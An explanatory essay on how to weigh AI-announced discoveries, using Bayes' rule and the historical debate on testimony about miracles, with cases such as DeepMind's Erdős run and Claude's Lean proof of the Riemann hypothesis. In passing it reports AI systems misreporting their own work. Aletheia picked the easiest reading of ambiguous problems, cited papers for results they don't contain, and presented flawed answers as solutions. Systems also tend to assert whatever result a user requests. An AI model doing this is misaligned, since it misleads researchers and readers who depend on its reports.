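# How to weigh surprising discoveries announced by AI systems

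## What an AI discovery claim says, and how evidence changes belief in it

Companies that build AI systems regularly announce discoveries that the systems have made or helped to make, such as proofs of theorems, new materials, biological findings and software flaws. Few readers can check these claims themselves, so most have to use the accompanying evidence and the record of similar earlier claims to decide how much to believe.

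Two announcements show the difficulty. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had solved them, and the post soon disappeared (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification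 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Until 2026, dismissing every discovery announced by an AI system was more reliable than believing every one. Some announcements in 2025 were false, but dismissing them all became a mistake in 2026, when at least one was correct. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are mistaken.

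### Five claims in one announcement

An announcement of an AI discovery usually bundles together five claims, and each can be true while the others are false:

- Correctness: the theorem holds, the material has the stated property, the flaw exists.
- Novelty: nobody had already known, published or privately shared the result before the AI produced it.
- Importance: the result matters, to a field or to people outside it.
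- AI origin: the AI produced the result, as opposed to the people working with it.
- Typicality: the result is a fair sample of what the system can do, and not the best of a great many attempts.

An AI system's answer to a mathematical problem can be correct without being new or important. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported every stage of filtering the answers in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Aletheia's own checking stage passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and human graders could mark 200 of them definitely right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one, because the problem's wording allowed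 an unintended reading. Of the remaining 13, eight already had solutions in the literature. The other five seemed new, but the team's experts thought none of them amounted to a research paper.

So DeepMind could have truthfully announced 63 correct answers to open Erdős problems. The announcement would have badly misled readers about the novelty, importance and typicality of the results. Only five were new, a success rate below 1% across 700 problems. Within weeks, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the work, moved one of those five to the list of rediscoveries.

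A discovery can matter much more to some people than to others. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. The conjecture was that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on formulas with *n* variables. Theorists had used it as a premise in proving many other problems hard, so the refutation matters a great deal to them. It changes nothing for someone with an actual formula to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

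AI origin is usually a matter of degree. In the account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the line of attack and found the right setting for it, and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a set of recommendations for AI-assisted work in information theory, advises against expressing the AI's share as a percentage, because a human's reformulation may make possible an AI's lemma, which in turn makes possible the rest of a human's proof. It recommends describing who did what. A large AI share also does not make a result more valuable. Feng and colleagues graded DeepMind's results on separate scales for autonomy and significance. They rated the solution to Erdős problem 652 as essentially autonomous but of negligible novelty, while they rated a paper on which two mathematicians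 had collaborated closely with the system as publishable research.

People often take evidence for one of the five claims as evidence for another. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a solution to Erdős problem 397, and Harmonic's Aristotle system turned it into Lean code that passed the computer's check. The check was excellent evidence that the solution was correct, but it didn't show whether it was new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the problem turned out to be an exercise from a 2012 selection test for China's school olympiad team.

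### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory gives a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move someone's belief. It needs two inputs. The *prior* is the probability given to a claim before the evidence at hand is counted. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule returns the *posterior*, the probability of the claim after the evidence is counted. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

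posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for a claim *H* and evidence *E*:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

In an illustrative example, one in a hundred claims of a certain kind is true, so the prior odds for such a claim are 1 to 99. The claim then passes a check that true claims pass 50 times as often as false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 50. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 50 to 99, which is a probability of 50/(50 + 99), or about 34%.

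Counting cases shows why that figure is right, though many people find it too low. Among 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. Suppose the check passes all the true claims and 2% of the false ones, which gives the ratio of 50. Then 100 true claims and 198 false ones pass, so a claim that passes is about 34% likely to be true. A reader who concludes that it is 98% likely to be true, because the check catches 98% of errors, has left out the prior. Passing a second check of the same quality would raise the probability to about 96%, provided that whatever caused the first check to pass a false claim would not also cause the second to pass it.

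The same evidence can leave two reasonable people with very different beliefs. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams once gave a 20% probability to P = NP, the proposition that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Lance Fortnow, writing on the blog Computational Complexity (2018), thought this nearly 20 points too high. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of P = NP would raise Williams's probability from 20% to about 93%, while someone who started at 0.1% would reach only about 5%. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, so any argument between them should be about their priors.

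A mathematical statement is either true or false, but it can still be given a probability, which describes what a person with limited time knows. The physicist Luboš Motl took roughly the opposite view of discrete mathematics, where he held that partial evidence cannot exist, according to Aaronson in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, observes that anyone with bounded computing power has to hold such beliefs, sometimes even about objects that mathematically cannot exist. Someone reading about a new proof is in that position.

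Each of the five claims has its own prior and its own likelihood ratio. For problem 397, the Lean check had an enormous ratio for correctness. Its ratio for novelty was about 1, which leaves belief unchanged, or perhaps slightly below 1, since a model can more easily prove something when its training data already contains a proof.

An announcement's wording is usually weak evidence, because people with a faulty proof describe it in much the same terms as people with a sound one. In April 2025, Logan (2025) offered the Lean community's forum a formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis that he said compiled fully and had no gaps, though he added that he was not claiming anything final. Mathematicians continued to treat the hypothesis as open. Alpöge's 2026 release was also Lean code that compiled, but dozens of other people compiled it too, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate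 tools to confirm that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. The code would have been very unlikely to pass these checks if the proof had been wrong.

### Two sources of surprise

A claim is surprising when its prior is low, either because the result itself seems false or because the result is quite believable but the system seems unable to have found it. The first kind of surprise is about the world, and the second is about the claimant. Fortnow drew a similar distinction in the same 2018 post. He wrote that complexity theory had recently produced surprising proofs, such as the proof that a computer can quickly test whether a number is prime, but that the theorems themselves "surprised no one".

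The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis was surprising because of who claimed it, rather than because the hypothesis was thought to be false. Motl, despite his doubts about discrete mathematics, had put the probability that it was true at 99.9%. But few people expected a proof in 2026. The projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast by Claude, which gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within a 40-day window. Mowshowitz says the forecast's worst error was to ignore the evidence in the question itself, since people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may already exist.

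The prior for a claimed discovery is roughly the probability that the result is true multiplied by the probability that the AI system would find it if it were true. For the Riemann hypothesis, the first factor was close to 1 and the second was tiny. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, both factors were low, and the refutation was surprising mostly because so much research had assumed that the conjecture was true. As an illustration, a theorist who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, and an AI a 10% chance of finding a refutation if it was, would have had a prior of 0.5%.

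A result that seems false needs a check of the argument, a second derivation by someone else, and an explanation of how it fits with the facts that made it look false. The refutation soon had all of these. OpenAI's paper came with a Lean proof, Anthropic released a paper of its own, and two researchers posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow, who wrote that post two days after the announcement, had not verified the proof but still thought it safe to give up the hypothesis. He also explained why the new algorithm leaves other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, as hard as before. Szeider's calculation also helps reconcile the result with earlier evidence, because if the algorithm beats brute force only on impossibly large inputs, no one's practical experience with 3-SAT counted against it.

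When the doubt is about the claimant, the useful evidence is how the system did on related problems, what help it had, and whether it can do the same again. A direct check of the result can make these questions irrelevant to correctness, as it did for the Riemann proof, but it leaves open whether the result came from the AI and whether it is typical of what the AI can do. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which took a single prompt each. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests of what Claude can do without such guidance.

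A surprise about a claimant also affects belief in its next announcement. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the prediction market price for someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction but said 5% had been too low.

### Who is speaking

A discovery claim typically reaches the public through the model, the person using it, the company that made it, and the press, and each can introduce an error. If each of the four in turn passes on the claim accurately 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the claim arrives intact about 81% of the time. The 95% figure is only an illustration and is probably too high.

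An AI discovery claim can be distorted first by the model's errors and then by the motives of its users and makers. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia tended to read an ambiguous question in the way that was easiest to answer, and that it sometimes cited real papers for results they do not contain. The same researchers, who work for an AI maker, note that promoters of AI have obvious reasons to exaggerate what it can do, and that mathematicians now have a reason to overstate AI's part in their own work because doing so brings publicity.

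The Erdős claim of 2025 grew as people repeated it. *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, in eWeek, traces it to a modest post. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote, accurately, that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil called them "previously unsolved", a small change of wording that turned a statement about a website into one about mathematics. The press could err in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. Bloom had objected to OpenAI's description, but he said that GPT-5 had found references and called its literature searching useful and impressive.

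An AI maker's announcement can make outside experts seem to have endorsed more than they have. Before OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, theorists it had approached wrote to their colleagues in a *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* (2026). They called the result a "claimed refutation" and warned that their names might appear in connection with the release. Readers who saw those names beside the announcement could easily have thought the theorists had confirmed the result.

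Sometimes experts can bypass the chain and check the evidence directly. Alpöge used the model and also worked for its maker, so he had both sets of motives to overstate. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, neither accepted nor dismissed the proof, and explained that experts still had to examine what the Lean code proved. They could do so without relying on Alpöge's word or Claude's because Alpöge had published the code.

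## When a report is enough to establish an improbable event

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when to believe a report of an improbable event. They began with miracles, and they worked out most of the mathematics needed to judge an AI company's announcement. Much of that mathematics depends on how likely the witness would have been to make this particular report if it were false, which people easily overlook.

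### Hume's maxim

In "Of Miracles" (1748), the philosopher David Hume imagined someone telling him that a dead man had come back to life. He would ask whether it was more likely that the person was lying or mistaken than that the event had happened, and would "always reject the greater miracle". His maxim was that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be more miraculous than the event. By a miracle Hume meant a violation of a law of nature, but he treated miracles as the extreme case of unusual events, so the maxim should hold for anything improbable.

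Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, turns the maxim into a formula. Suppose that a certain kind of witness is wrong with probability *f*, whatever the subject, and that the event has a prior of *m*. The chance that the event happens and the witness correctly reports it is *m*(1 − *f*). The chance that it doesn't happen and the witness reports it anyway is (1 − *m*)*f*. The report is more likely true than false when the first quantity is larger, and that condition simplifies to

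*f* < *m*

For a report to establish an improbable event, the witness has to be wrong less often than the event happens. Millican's example is a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1 in 1,002 chance of having it, because false positives vastly outnumber true ones. Most people guess much higher. Psychologists now call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with noticing it more than two centuries before they did.

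In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Earman gives Hume no such credit. He reads the maxim as comparing the probability that the event happened, given the report, with the probability that it didn't, given the report. On that reading, Hume's advice is to believe a report when it makes the event more likely than not, which is true but unhelpful. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had proposed a slightly different version in 1996, comparing the probability that both the event and the testimony occurred with the probability that the testimony occurred without the event. Earman points out that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. Nygaard likewise finds that, in general, a formula based on the probability of the miracle given the testimony is valid, with a qualification, but not useful, while one based on the miracle's unconditional probability is invalid.

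Millican replies that Hume wrote of testimony "of such a kind", and so must have meant the general record of a type of witness, which a listener can know before hearing the report. This seems the better reading of Hume's text, and it makes the maxim a substantive claim that could be false.

Earman and Millican also disagree about whether Hume gave miracles a probability of exactly zero. If he did, no evidence could have changed his mind, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Earman thinks Hume's rule for learning from experience commits him to a probability of zero. Millican answers with a sentence from a letter Hume wrote in 1761, which Earman quotes without its final clause. In that clause, Hume says that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one.

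A prior of zero is a mistake, whether or not Hume intended one. His critic Richard Price pointed out that even if a die of unknown construction has shown the same face a million times in a row, it is still only probable that the next throw will show that face. Earman puts the probability at 1,000,001 in 1,000,002 under the rule Price used. Price also retold the story of a king of Siam who refused to believe that water freezes. The king had plenty of experience of water, but none in a cold country. People who had watched AI systems fail at research mathematics until 2025 were in a similar position in 2026, because their experience was of other systems.

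### Price's lottery

Price was a minister and a pioneer of insurance mathematics, and he had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability. He replied to Hume in 1767 in a dissertation that Earman reprints. He mainly argued that people constantly, and rightly, accept reports of things that were far less probable than an error by the witness. Any particular lottery result is extremely improbable, yet the most ordinary testimony is enough to establish it. Someone who followed Hume's maxim strictly could never believe a lottery result. Hume wrote to Price that the argument was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

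Price gave no exact figures for his example of a newspaper reporting a lottery, but an illustration shows why he was right about it. A lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper that prints the correct winning number 99% of the time reports that ticket 482,117 has won. The prior for that ticket was one in a million, and the paper is wrong one time in a hundred, so the chance of an error (*f*) is 10,000 times the prior (*m*), and by Hume's maxim nobody should believe the paper.

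The likelihood ratio gives a different answer:

- If ticket 482,117 won, the paper prints that number with probability 0.99.
- If another ticket won, the paper makes a mistake with probability 0.01, and the mistake could name any of 999,999 wrong numbers. The chance that it names 482,117 is therefore 0.01/999,999, or about one in 100 million.

Dividing 0.99 by 0.01/999,999 gives a ratio of about 99 million. The prior odds were 1 to 999,999, so the posterior odds are 99 to 1 and the report is 99% likely to be true. The number of tickets doesn't affect this result, because adding tickets reduces the chance that this one won and the chance that a mistaken report would name it by the same factor.

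Suppose a friend says, "My ticket won." She is also right 99% of the time about whether her ticket won. If it won, she says so with probability 0.99. If it lost, she says it won with probability 0.01, because the only way to be wrong about a losing ticket is to say it won. The ratio of these probabilities is only 99, so the posterior probability that she won is about 1 in 10,000. If a million people like her held one ticket each, about 10,000 losers would say they had won, and very probably so would the one real winner.

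The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out both cases in 1814. In his version, a witness who is wrong one time in ten says that number 79 was drawn from an urn containing a thousand numbers. The probability that it was is 9/10. If the same witness reports a white ball from an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones, the probability that the ball was white is only 9 in 1,008, less than 1%. This is because the witness reports white every time he is wrong about a black ball.

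Price had missed this difference. He believed that an event reported by an honest witness is always as probable as the witness is reliable. He imagined someone drawing a ball in the dark from a hundred, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reporting that it is black. Price thought the report would give a 90% probability (odds of nine to one) that the ball was black, whether the hundred included 33 black balls, ten or only one. If the witness is equally likely to mistake either colour for the other, the probabilities are actually 82%, 50% and 8%.

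Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, traces the error to a shift between two meanings of reliability. "Right 99% of the time" can describe how often the witness reports correctly, given what happened, or how often a particular report is correct, given what the witness said. If 99% of a newspaper's reports of astonishing events have turned out true, then the next one is 99% likely to be true, with no further calculation needed. Price himself admitted that his point, put this way, was almost too obvious to state. But few sources have a track record specific to astonishing reports. An AI system that answers 99% of ordinary test questions correctly is reliable in Millican's first sense, but its reports of astonishing results could still be mostly false.

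### Where the errors go

The newspaper and the friend are equally reliable and differ only in how their errors are spread. Let *s* be the probability that a witness who gets it wrong makes this particular false report. Then

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1-f}{f \times s}$$

For the friend, *s* is 1, and for the newspaper it is 1/999,999. A report is more likely true than false when the ratio (1 − *f*)/(*fs*) is greater than the prior odds against the event. When *s* is 1, this condition is Hume's, *f* < *m*. For the newspaper reporting a fair lottery, it becomes *f* < 1/2, so the newspaper only has to be right more often than wrong. Hume's rule is therefore correct for witnesses like the friend but fails for witnesses like the newspaper, as Price found.

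Most everyday reports are more like the newspaper's. Millican gives the example of a BBC radio announcement in April 1967 that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National. Suppose one in twenty such announcements is mistaken, which is a harsh assumption. Mistakes would then be more common than wins by a horse at those odds, yet listeners were right to believe the BBC. If a mistaken announcement were equally likely to name any of forty losing horses, the report would be about 88% likely to be true.

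A small bias in the errors can undo this. Suppose one in a thousand of the lottery paper's errors names ticket 482,117, perhaps because somebody at the paper owns it. The ratio drops from 99 million to 99,000, and the probability drops from 99% to 9%. Laplace made a similar calculation for his witness to a draw from a thousand numbers. If the witness has a stake in number 79 and therefore names it in one out of nine false reports, the probability that it was drawn falls from 90% to 7.5%.

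Price understood this point, even though he had overlooked the black and white balls. He wrote that people would at once believe a report that number 1500 was drawn first in a lottery but would hesitate to believe that it was number 1, although both are equally improbable. Number 1 is the kind of result that someone would make up. In another example, a group of people bet that a certain number will be drawn first. They doubt a man who knows about the bet when he reports that it was, but they believe the same report from a stranger who has never heard of the bet, because he would have no reason to name that number unless it had been drawn.

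An AI system asked to prove a theorem is like the man who knows about the bet, because the request indicates which result the user wants. When the system is wrong, it tends to report that result. In Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems, more than two-thirds of the answers that graders could judge were fundamentally flawed, though the system had presented each one as a solution. A system's bare claim to have proved a theorem therefore has a small likelihood ratio, even if the system is usually right about other things.

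A system that returns one specific object is more like the newspaper reporting a lottery result. If someone asks it for the factors of an RSA number, a product of two large primes published as a challenge, it could name any of a vast number of wrong pairs. Factors have a further advantage over a lottery result because anyone can check them by multiplying, so the reader doesn't need to estimate the system's reliability.

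OpenAI's Erdős announcement of October 2025 contained both kinds of report. GPT-5 had pointed to specific papers, and a model that was guessing would seldom have named one that really solved the problem. The claim that the problems had been unsolved was yes-or-no, so it could be wrong in only one way.

A user can sometimes turn one kind of witness into the other by changing the question. If the user asks a system to show that a constant equals 7/12 and the system errs, it will probably produce a faulty argument for 7/12. If the user asks only for the constant's value, a faulty argument could lead to almost any number, so an answer of 7/12 is much better evidence. This works only if the system's errors are spread over many values. When many textbooks give the same well-known wrong value, a system trained on them may well repeat it, and *s* is then large even though the answer looks specific.

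The formula also assumes that the witness is equally likely to err whatever the truth is. Hume and Price both made that assumption, and Millican thinks both were wrong to. Someone looking across a foggy loch at dusk is unlikely to mistake a monster for a log exactly as often as a log for a monster. To judge a surprising report, a reader needs to know how often the witness raises false alarms, which an overall accuracy figure can hide. A system that almost never misses a real software flaw may still report many that aren't there.

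Laplace raised a harder case, in which two believable reports together imply something unbelievable. One witness reports seeing a man dead two weeks ago, and another reports seeing him alive yesterday. To put numbers on such cases, Laplace imagined one urn with a million white balls and another with a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one urn, puts it into the other and then draws from that second urn. One witness reports that the first ball drawn was white, and another reports that the second was white. Each witness is right nine times in ten, so either report alone would be 90% likely to be true. But both can be true only if a white ball went into the urn of black ones and was then drawn back out. Given the two reports, the probability of that is about 1 in 222,000, so one of the witnesses has almost certainly made a mistake. Similarly, when a series of ordinary-looking steps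 leads an AI system to an extraordinary conclusion, the conclusion is a reason to doubt the steps, even for a reader who found each of them plausible.

### What more witnesses add

The likelihood ratios of independent witnesses multiply. If an event has a prior probability of one in a million, and each yes-or-no witness, like the friend, has a ratio of 99, then two witnesses who report the event raise its probability to about 1%. Three have a combined ratio of 970,299, which brings the odds to about even, and a fourth brings them to 96 to 1.

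Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical computers, used this in 1838 to answer Hume, who he thought had claimed that no number of witnesses could prove a miracle. Babbage supposed that a trillion people had died without one coming back to life, and that each witness to a resurrection told one falsehood for every ten truths. He calculated that 25 such witnesses, if independent, would meet Hume's condition in its strictest form. Thirteen would be enough to make the resurrection more likely than not, since each witness multiplies the odds by ten.

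Babbage assumed that each witness tells the truth more often than not, but Earman shows that each need only be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. For example, very unreliable witnesses might report a real event 90% of the time and an unreal one 60% of the time. Each report would multiply the odds of the event by only 1.5, but 35 independent reports would make a one-in-a-million event more likely than not. Philip Dawid and Donald Gillies put Hume's argument into Bayesian form in 1989, and Rodney Holder used a similar treatment in *Hume on Miracles* (1998) to show that testimonies which individually fail Hume's test can together establish a miracle.

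Witnesses who are as likely to report an event when it didn't happen as when it did (a likelihood ratio of 1) add no evidence, however many there are. An anonymous essay of 1699, which Earman also reprints, gave a rule by which ten witnesses who are each half credible provide 1023/1024 of certainty. The rule can hold in special circumstances. But if "half credible" means that a witness answers yes to a yes-or-no question half the time regardless of the truth, ten such witnesses give no reason to change one's belief. Ten AI reviewers that approve every proof they see likewise provide no evidence that a proof is correct.

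Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence when they agree on something specific, because witnesses who err independently will rarely make the same mistake when many are possible. Laplace considered two witnesses, one right nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn. The probability that they are wrong is 1 in 2,080 if the urn held a hundred numbers, and 1 in 22 if it held only two.

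Agreement between witnesses can also change how far a listener should trust them. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann study this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), using a model in which a witness is either reliable and tells the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. Suppose that one of a hundred suspects committed a crime, and that two witnesses each have a 50% chance of being reliable. If one witness names a suspect, that suspect is about 51% likely to be guilty. If the second independently names the same person, the probability of guilt rises to 99%, and the probability that a given witness is reliable rises from 50% to 98%.

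The same two witnesses provide much weaker evidence when they answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose an unreliable witness says yes half the time, and both witnesses say yes when asked whether suspect 17 did it. The suspect is then only about 8% likely to be guilty. The probability that a given witness is reliable drops from 50% to below 6%, because a yes to something so improbable usually comes from an unreliable witness. So if two AI systems independently produce the same unexpected formula, their agreement is evidence for both the formula and the systems' reliability. If they only agree that a user's surprising conjecture is true, it may be better to conclude that they agree too easily.

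Reports that fit together well are not necessarily likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable, even when the witnesses are equally reliable.

Reports of different events can make it very likely that at least one of the events happened while leaving each one doubtful. If ten unrelated claims are each 30% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is true is about 97%. Earman finds that two witnesses to different miracles can make it more likely that some miracle happened than either witness could alone, if the witnesses' independence and reliability and the relation between the miracles meet certain conditions. So a company that releases hundreds of results at once can give readers excellent reason to think that its system has found something new, but little reason to rely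 on any particular result.

### When witnesses can fail together

All of this depends on the witnesses being independent, which means that once we know the truth, one witness's report gives no further information about what another will say. Independent witnesses can still agree most of the time, since they are reporting on the same event. Earman gives the example of people who believe that aliens have abducted them. Many draw similar pictures of their captors, and he takes this as evidence that they have seen the same television programmes.

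Hume imagined two cases with many witnesses. He would believe that the whole earth was dark for eight days in 1600 if authors in all languages and travellers from every country agreed about it. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died and returned to the throne a month later, even if her doctors, the whole court and Parliament all said so. The only reason he gave was that human dishonesty and foolishness were likelier than such a miracle. A better reason to treat the cases differently is that a court can conspire or deceive itself as a group, while independent writers scattered across the world could hardly do so.

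A shared cause of error limits what any number of witnesses can establish. Suppose that with probability *c* something makes all the witnesses report the event whether or not it happened. The probability that they all report it is then at least *c* if it didn't happen and at most 1 if it did, so the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*c*. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a shared error caps the ratio at 1,000.

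The table applies this to an event with a prior of one in a million and witnesses who are each right 99% of the time when the shared cause isn't operating. The figures are illustrative.

| Witnesses who agree | Combined ratio if independent | Probability of the event | Combined ratio with a 1-in-1,000 shared error | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.01% | 90 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1% | 891 | 0.09% |
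| 3 | 970,299 | 49% | 969 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 96 million | 99% | 961 | 0.1% |

Allowing for a shared error barely changes the result for one witness, but it matters a great deal for four. Four reports make the event nearly certain if the shared error is ignored, but leave it about a thousand to one against if the error is included. With the shared error included, the ratio even falls slightly from the third witness to the fourth, because a fourth witness is one more person who might fail to report a real event.

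After the first two or three witnesses, the most useful new one is therefore someone the shared cause could not have affected. Two more witnesses of the same quality, from outside the group and independent of each other, would raise the probability from 0.1% to about 90%, whereas a hundred more from inside the group would not raise it at all.

AI systems share causes of error in ways that people usually don't. Reports from five copies of one model are closer to one independent report than to five, and models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from the same text. Two proof checkers can both fail if they check a formal statement that doesn't match the theorem as stated in words. Human reviewers also lose their independence when they all work from a summary the system wrote.

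The chance of a common failure, *c*, is hard to estimate because an unnoticed shared error looks exactly like agreement. Even a rough guess is useful, though. A claim that several checks together leave a one-in-a-billion chance of error implies that *c* is at most one in a billion, which few people could defend for any group of people or programs.

### The slogan about extraordinary evidence

Many people know only one rule about surprising announcements, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the phrase in 1979, in a book that discussed levitation, alien visitors and similar claims, but the idea is much older. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces it back through the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who asked for "extraordinary proof" in the 1970s, to Laplace and the eighteenth-century debate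 on miracles. Earman considers the rule a platitude because everyone in that debate, including Hume's opponents, already accepted that miracles needed very strong evidence. They disagreed about whether anyone had produced it.

In odds form, the slogan follows from Bayes' rule. The required likelihood ratio is the odds a reader wants to end with divided by the odds they started with. To be 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1, a reader needs a ratio of 19 for a claim with a prior probability of one half, about 1,900 for a prior of one in a hundred, and about 19 million for a prior of one in a million.

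But the rule sets only the size of the ratio, not the kind of evidence that supplies it. Four ordinary, independent witnesses together supply a ratio of 96 million. Multiplying two numbers takes only school arithmetic, yet it gives overwhelming evidence that they are the factors of a third number. Deming is right that extraordinary evidence is not a separate category with its own standards.

Deming's main complaint is that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so people use the slogan to dismiss whatever they find unfamiliar. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cooling. They cited sediments of that age containing glass and carbon spherules, extra iridium and signs of widespread fires. Two critics called this an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, and warned that taking spectacular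 stories seriously would damage science's credibility. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, the useful response would have been to estimate how likely those sediments were to form without an impact.

Deming's own definition creates new problems. He calls a claim extraordinary only if a huge number of observations support its exact opposite, and he defines extraordinary evidence as an even larger number of observations in its favour. If people have seen lead fall a million times, he writes, it would take a million and one observations to establish that a piece of lead can hang in the air. But he thinks a claim to have produced heat by cold fusion is extraordinary only if many identical experiments have already failed. If even one detail of the experiment is new, he counts the evidence as one observation in favour and none against.

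Counting observations in this way ignores how informative each one is. One carefully controlled observation that would almost never occur if the claim were false can outweigh a million casual ones. An experiment that nobody has tried before still has a prior, which depends on established theory and on how similar claims have turned out. A reader who followed Deming's rule would have to start out favouring every inventor's claim if the machine differed slightly from the last one. The rule is partly right, as his aeroplane example shows. Millions of falling stones were never good evidence against flight, since stones have no wings or engines, so the prior for a flying machine should have been far higher than the prior for a floating stone.

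People can misuse the slogan against AI discoveries in the same way, by asking for some special kind of evidence because an AI was involved. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs to pass a check that a wrong proof would almost never pass. If the proof is correct, it needs no further support just because its source was surprising. The slogan can also mislead in the AI's favour, if readers mistake impressive evidence for strong evidence. The Riemann proof's 17 million lines of code are extraordinary, but a system that produces text easily could also write a faulty proof of that length, so the length alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

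## Setting a prior from the record of earlier claims

How much evidence a claim needs depends on its prior. People usually set a prior by checking how often similar earlier claims, called the *reference class*, have turned out to be true. If 30 of the last 100 similar announcements turned out to be true, 30% is a reasonable prior for the next one, before considering the evidence for it.

Every announcement belongs to many classes of claim, and these can give very different priors. When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people had been claiming to prove it for over a century. By Laplace's rule, after *s* successes in *n* tries, the probability that the next try succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If there had been 200 earlier claims, all wrong, the rule would give about 0.5%. But a mathematician at an AI company had also published the proof as Lean code that compiled, and perhaps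 95% of such proofs are right. In odds, the second prior is nearly 4,000 times the first. These figures are illustrations, but the gap between them is realistic.

Narrowing a reference class and updating on evidence are two ways of using the same facts. A reader who starts from the second class has already taken the Lean code into account and would be counting it twice by treating it as new evidence, while one who starts from the first class still needs to update on it. If a compiled proof of this kind is 4,000 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, both readers end up about 95% confident in the claim.

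### What the cases should have in common

A prior should depend more on the kind of question than on the field. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for mathematical objects, and keeps improving the ones that do best. It suits problems that ask for an object with good numerical properties, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) warns that it is not a general-purpose solver. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it improved slightly on the best known answer in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. So if AlphaEvolve's users say that it has slightly improved a numerical bound, one in three is a sensible prior. That figure would be far too high for a claim that it had proved a deep general theorem.

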